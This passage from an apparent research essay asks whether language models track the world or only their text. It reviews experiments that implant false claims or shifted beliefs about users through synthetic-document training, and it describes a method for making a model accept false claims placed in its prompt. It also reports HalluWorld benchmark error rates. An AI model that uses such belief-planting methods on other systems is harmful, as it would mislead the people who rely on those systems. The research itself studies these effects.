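News reports directly contradicted the claim about Dustin Johnson, yet it was much easier to implant. This fits a model that represents the world, because little else in the world depends on which tour a golfer joins. But there is also far less text about his career than about gravity. Across the four classes, claims that conflict with more of the world also tend to conflict with more text, so the experiment cannot separate the explanations.

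A better test would control how much text supports each side. Krestnikov (2026) did this for mathematics in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, training small models from scratch on 5,000 problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In another, they followed a false rule that applied to every problem of the same type.

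His measure compares the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution the error-making program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions).

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models (86 million weights) scored 59.0%, so it somewhat favored the correct solutions. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%. The wrong solutions were slightly shorter, which raises their probability, and on problems whose solutions were the same length it scored 49.3%.

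These models did not prefer truth over a falsehood that was just as common and systematic. Krestnikov reports one exception, a score of 55.6% for a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a solution. He has no tested explanation for it.

The result makes it less likely that training on prediction favours truth in itself. It fits the view that the rest of the text counteracted the gravity claim. But besides repeating Newton's law, that text describes planets, tides and satellites, which the law helps to predict. Krestnikov's models had no such descriptions to learn from, because their text contained only the problems. A larger model could have learned from such descriptions how planets, tides and satellites are related.

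Researchers could test this by trying to implant two kinds of false claim in a model, both of which the training text contradicts directly about equally often. One kind would change an isolated detail, such as the year a building opened. The other would conflict with many well-known things, such as a claim that an obscure material behaves in a way ordinary chemistry rules out. Both should be equally hard to implant if only direct contradiction matters, but the second kind should be harder if the model works out what follows from a claim. A sceptic could still say that the model was checking the claim against what its text implies, since it learned chemistry from text too.

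### A probe fitted before the text changed

Slocum and colleagues trained their probes on models that had already read the synthetic documents, so training might have changed what the probes detected. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) avoided this by fitting a truth probe to the original Qwen3-32B and leaving it fixed. They trained the probe on statements about cities and Spanish translations, along with negations of those statements, all unrelated to the new training.

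The researchers then trained copies of the model on four collections of about 12,400 documents each. All four described the same tasks and settings but gave AI chatbot users a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate goals, or just getting a task done. For each copy, the fixed probe scored the motive in its training documents as truer than the other three. The scores also changed as expected when the researchers negated the claims.

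Actual chatbot users had the same motives throughout. At most one of the four descriptions of their main motive can be right, so the probe must have favoured a false description in at least three of the four cases. This is evidence that the model's existing way of marking truth had changed with the text, and it is stronger evidence than a probe trained afterwards could give.

The new descriptions also affected decisions. In a game where the model could send money to another player, who might return some, the models trained on exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of giving little back and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The documents did not describe such games, so a stored sentence about chatbot users would not explain the difference. A general tendency to write about suspicious people might explain it, although that tendency would have to differ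 between people and devices.

A truth reading may also shift because training on synthetic documents makes a model more credulous in general. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that this training made models treat unrelated invented things as real, which they call reality drift. After such training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from science fiction, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. For Harry Potter, the figure rose from 1% to 55%.

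Across four versions of the experiment, the gap between the average probabilities Qwen3-14B gave to real and made-up things fell from 87 percentage points to 31. Truth probes also separated the two less well. But general credulity would not explain why a probe classified a formerly accepted truth as false in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, or why each of the four models in *Social Priors* favoured the motive in its own documents.

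Nutter and colleagues also reduced the drift by training the model as it was before post-training, then adding the resulting change in weights to the finished chatbot. This implanted belief in the intended invented things just as well, with a gap of 70 points between real things and other made-up things. A marker on each document, like the one Slocum and colleagues used, also removed much of the drift. Future experiments on implanted claims could use either method and test unrelated claims as a control.

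### False claims in the prompt

Training is a slow way to change what text a model has read, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to accept any claim they put in a marked place in its prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, they trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by the claim it was about, and then tested it on claims it had not trained on.

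They counted an answer as a success if it used the claim without mentioning that the claim came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation in a middle layer makes more probable in the output. They checked how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared while the model processed an answer that relied on a claim in the prompt. In the original model, these words appeared strongly when the claim was false, so the readings matched the training text, which contradicted the claim, rather than the prompt, which stated it. After the new training, the words appeared about as weakly for false claims in the marked place as for true ones.

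A model can therefore register a statement as false even when the surrounding text presents it as true, which is evidence against the idea that it accepts whatever it has just read. But training that took fairly little compute removed the sign of disbelief for claims the model had never seen. Sutradhar and Roger warn that a further stage of training directly rewarded success on their main measure, which makes that measure less trustworthy. Their models also defended claims less well than models trained on documents about a single claim, and they remained weak on egregious claims. The lens may show only that words about falsity have disappeared, and the model may still register the falsehood in some other way.

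### Worlds recorded by a program

The other way to separate text from facts is to change the world and see whether the model's answers change to match. This is hard with real bridges but easy in a simulation, where a program records the exact state of everything in it.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, set out what such a test has to specify. A reference world consists of its possible states, the possible histories of interaction with it, and the rules for which combinations can occur. A view function determines how much of this world the model gets to see. A conflict policy says which source to trust when two disagree, for example the model's own observation over a written sign. Together these fix a function T that labels any claim c, made in response to an input x, as true, false or unknown. An answer contains a hallucination if

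T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in the answer.

Whether a statement is a hallucination depends on the reference world, which many benchmarks leave unstated. "Sherlock Holmes has no real address" is a hallucination if the reference world is that of a supplied story, but not if it is ours.

The same researchers describe hallucination as inaccurate internal modelling of a world. Their formula, however, includes only the claims in an answer and the reference world, so a lookup table could satisfy or fail it as easily as a model with a detailed internal map.

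The benchmark *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition in three settings. The first is a set of grid worlds with rooms, doors, fires, floods and rivers. The second uses chess positions reached by random legal moves, so that models cannot rely on familiar games. The third uses records of software tasks on a real Linux computer. Programs compute the right answers for the grids and chess boards. For the computer tasks, a language model wrote the questions and answers from records of file changes.

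The table gives the share of wrong answers for four of the models. The first two could reason at length before answering, while the other two had only 256 tokens, which accounts for part of the difference in error rates.

| Model | Grid: reading what is visible | Grid: predicting effects | Chess | Computer: all questions | Computer: right answer is "cannot determine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25.3% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 23.1% |
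| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 25.2% | 24.7% | 15.7% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 29.0% | 62.9% | 38.4% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 22.4% | 31.6% | 59.8% | 51.0% | 63.5% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the gaps between types of question matter more than the exact rates. The best models identified visible objects almost perfectly but often failed to predict which squares a fire or flood would reach. Extra reasoning did not always help, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on these predictions from 20.1% to 25.2%.

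In some levels, as with the misreported bridges, a signpost contradicts what the model observes, and the policy is to trust the observation. Even strong models sometimes followed the sign. In a level where a river carries objects along, models tended to repeat the positions on an outdated notice instead of working out how far the objects had drifted. One version of the chess tests included a line of standard notation with two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, even though the correct board was also in view.

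Trusting written statements too readily does not explain every such error. In one level, Claude Opus 4.6 made more mistakes with an accurate notice board (42.0%) than without one (28.4%). Perhaps the written rules distracted it from the events it could observe.

When the grid changes, the description that the model receives changes too, so correct answers show that its output depends on the current state of the simulated world. But the observation and the sign both reach the model as text, so part of its task is to decide which of two conflicting passages in its prompt has more authority. Someone who thinks that models only reconcile statements could cite success on these levels as a good example.

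The questions about rivers and floods are harder to explain in this way, because no passage gives the answer. To predict where an object will be in five steps, a system has to combine the object's position, the direction of the current and the time. A short program could do this too, and many people would say that such a program represents the river, at least in a modest sense. *HalluWorld* does not test whether the language models do anything similar internally. Liu and colleagues leave this for later work and suggest intervening on activations as one way to test it.

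### Sensors, searches and executed code

Models that run programs or read instruments can learn about real changes. The computer tasks in *HalluWorld* come close to this. Commands ran on a real file system, and 187 of the 529 questions test whether a model relies on the latest output instead of an older value. But a different model chose the commands, and the models under test read a recording, so they could not run their own commands to resolve a doubt.

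Reynolds expects each new channel to help mainly with the questions that need it. Access to records should help with recent or obscure facts that someone has written down. Images should help a model recognise objects but not take exact measurements. Running code should help most when the model uses the results to revise its work. Ratings from people should mainly make answers suit the conversation better, unless the raters check the facts.

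In his proposed clinical experiment, a system can either search medical guidelines or use a measuring device, and it must answer questions that require one or the other. A version with bridges might produce the following results, with figures invented to show the pattern he predicts.

| System | Bridges' official weight limits | Whether bridges are open now |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60% right | 60% right |
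| Model with a search of official records | 95% right | 65% right |
| Model with sensors on the barriers | 60% right | 95% right |

If searching records improved both columns equally, that would count against Reynolds. It might mean that any extra material in the prompt makes a model answer more carefully. But the predicted pattern would not prove his account, because a rival could explain it just by saying that each channel supplies relevant information.

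Reynolds therefore proposes a test in which two equally accurate checking programs receive the same information and review a model's answers. One comes from the same family as the model and tends to share its mistakes. He predicts that the other will be more useful.

Suppose the model is wrong about 20 of 100 bridges, and each checker is wrong about 10. The related checker repeats 8 of the model's mistakes, and the unrelated one repeats 2. Whenever a checker disagrees with the model, an inspector visits the bridge. The related checker flags 12 mistakes and 2 correct answers, so the inspector makes 14 visits and 8 mistakes remain. The unrelated checker flags 18 mistakes and 8 correct answers, so the inspector makes 26 visits and 2 mistakes remain. If the system instead adopted the checker's answer each time, both versions would make 10 mistakes, so the benefit of independence depends on what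 happens after a disagreement.

Another of his tests compares a system with a frozen copy of a record to one with a live connection to it. After the record changes, only the second system should update its answers. This would show that a change can reach the output, but a barrier switch wired to a printer would show the same thing.

Reynolds accepts, more generally, that if anything that helps a system can count as information, an explanation based on information can fit any pattern of right and wrong answers. Behaviour alone then cannot show how the system used the information, so researchers also need evidence about how the system was built and how information flows inside it.

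To test for representation more directly, researchers could have a model plan several ambulance journeys, then close a bridge and let only a sensor report the change. They could then check whether one internal state changes and whether that change alters every plan that used the bridge. If they prevented the state from changing and the model kept sending ambulances to the closed bridge, they would have good evidence that the sensor's signal affected the plans through that state. A critic could still say that the state represents the sensor's signal instead of the bridge, as with the frog's cells. If the model also received images from a camera, and the state followed the camera when the sensor jammed, it would be harder to argue that the state was only about the sensor.

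### Facts that no text states

A model may also learn a fact that no one has written down. Suppose its training text never mentions whether bridge 17 is open. One document says the school bus from the north bank now takes 40 minutes instead of 15. Another says the dairy has sent its lorries round by bridge 23. A reader with enough such clues would conclude that bridge 17 had closed. If the model says the bridge is closed, it has not copied that answer from any report.

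*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this ability with five tasks. It trained models on examples that contained a fact only implicitly, then asked about the fact directly. The models could state the fact and combine it with other knowledge in new tasks, without writing out any reasoning first. In some cases, training on examples worked when putting examples in the prompt did not. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are now old.

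*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) continues this work by studying how models use facts from earlier training to interpret later examples. It also discusses experiments on source reliability, in which models were trained on examples that agreed with one source and contradicted another. The models absorbed more of what the source that matched the examples had said.

Learning which sources to trust could matter when most of the text is wrong. Suppose the travel times in a model's training text usually fit one newspaper's reports and conflict with another's. The second newspaper then reports that bridge 40 is open, ten websites copy it, and only the first newspaper reports a closure. A model that had learned to trust the first newspaper might answer "closed" despite eleven reports that the bridge is open. That would be evidence against the idea that the model registers only what most of its text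 says.

The model would still be comparing reports with other records. A ministry that also falsified the travel times could make the unreliable newspaper seem reliable. But people judge distant sources in much the same way.

A stronger reply is that the model represents what its text implies. If the model reasons well from its evidence, the experiment gives the same reading whether the model represents "bridge 17 is closed" or "the text implies that bridge 17 is closed". One of these can be true and the other false only when the text is misleading, and even then the readings are the same. An experiment that uses only text can do little more to distinguish representing the world from representing everything a careful reader could infer. It does rule out the simpler view that the model stores only what someone has stated.

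Researchers also have to keep the answer out of the training text in these experiments, which they can do by writing the examples themselves. With text from the web, they would have to search for every paraphrase of the answer, and a surprising answer from the model might come from a page they had missed.

### Forecasts of events after training

Forecasts avoid the problem of testers missing a page that states the answer, because nobody can have reported an event that has not happened yet. Testers must collect a model's probabilities before the event and score them afterwards. If they collect them after the event, the answer may leak, since the model may have trained on newer text than its makers say, and a search engine may return pages published after the event.

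Suppose that on a typical flood night 10 of the 100 bridges close. A program that always gives each bridge a 10% chance of closing has an average squared error of

(10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.09.

A model instead gives a 50% chance to 16 low bridges and 2% to the other 84. If 8 of the low bridges and 2 of the others close, its average squared error is

(16 × 0.5² + 2 × 0.98² + 82 × 0.02²) / 100 ≈ 0.06.

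The lower error shows that the model has useful information about which bridges will close, not just how many usually do. That information could come from a representation of bridges and rivers, or from a simple association between "low" and "flood". Testers could separate these explanations by including cases where the association misleads, such as a low bridge with a new flood barrier upstream.

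The choice of events matters too. Slocum and colleagues noticed this when they tested claims about newsworthy events that happened after the training text ended, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. Even the unaltered model often favoured false versions in which these events did not happen. The events had been surprising, so a sensible forecaster would also have done badly. Testers need to choose their questions before they know which outcomes will make the news.

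A model that forecasts well can't just be repeating reports of the outcome, but it may still be predicting what an expert would say. Cases where the experts are wrong can help show whether it is. If a model and a group of experts disagree about whether each of 20 bridges will close, and the model is right about 15, luck is an unlikely explanation. With even odds on each bridge, and assuming that the bridges close independently, the model would do at least that well only about 2% of the time.

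Combining several experts' forecasts often gives a better forecast than any one expert's, so a model might beat each expert by averaging what they would say. It should therefore also have to beat the best combined forecast. The correlated forecasting errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* would fit the view that the three models draw on the same body of opinion, though events that surprised all three could also explain them.
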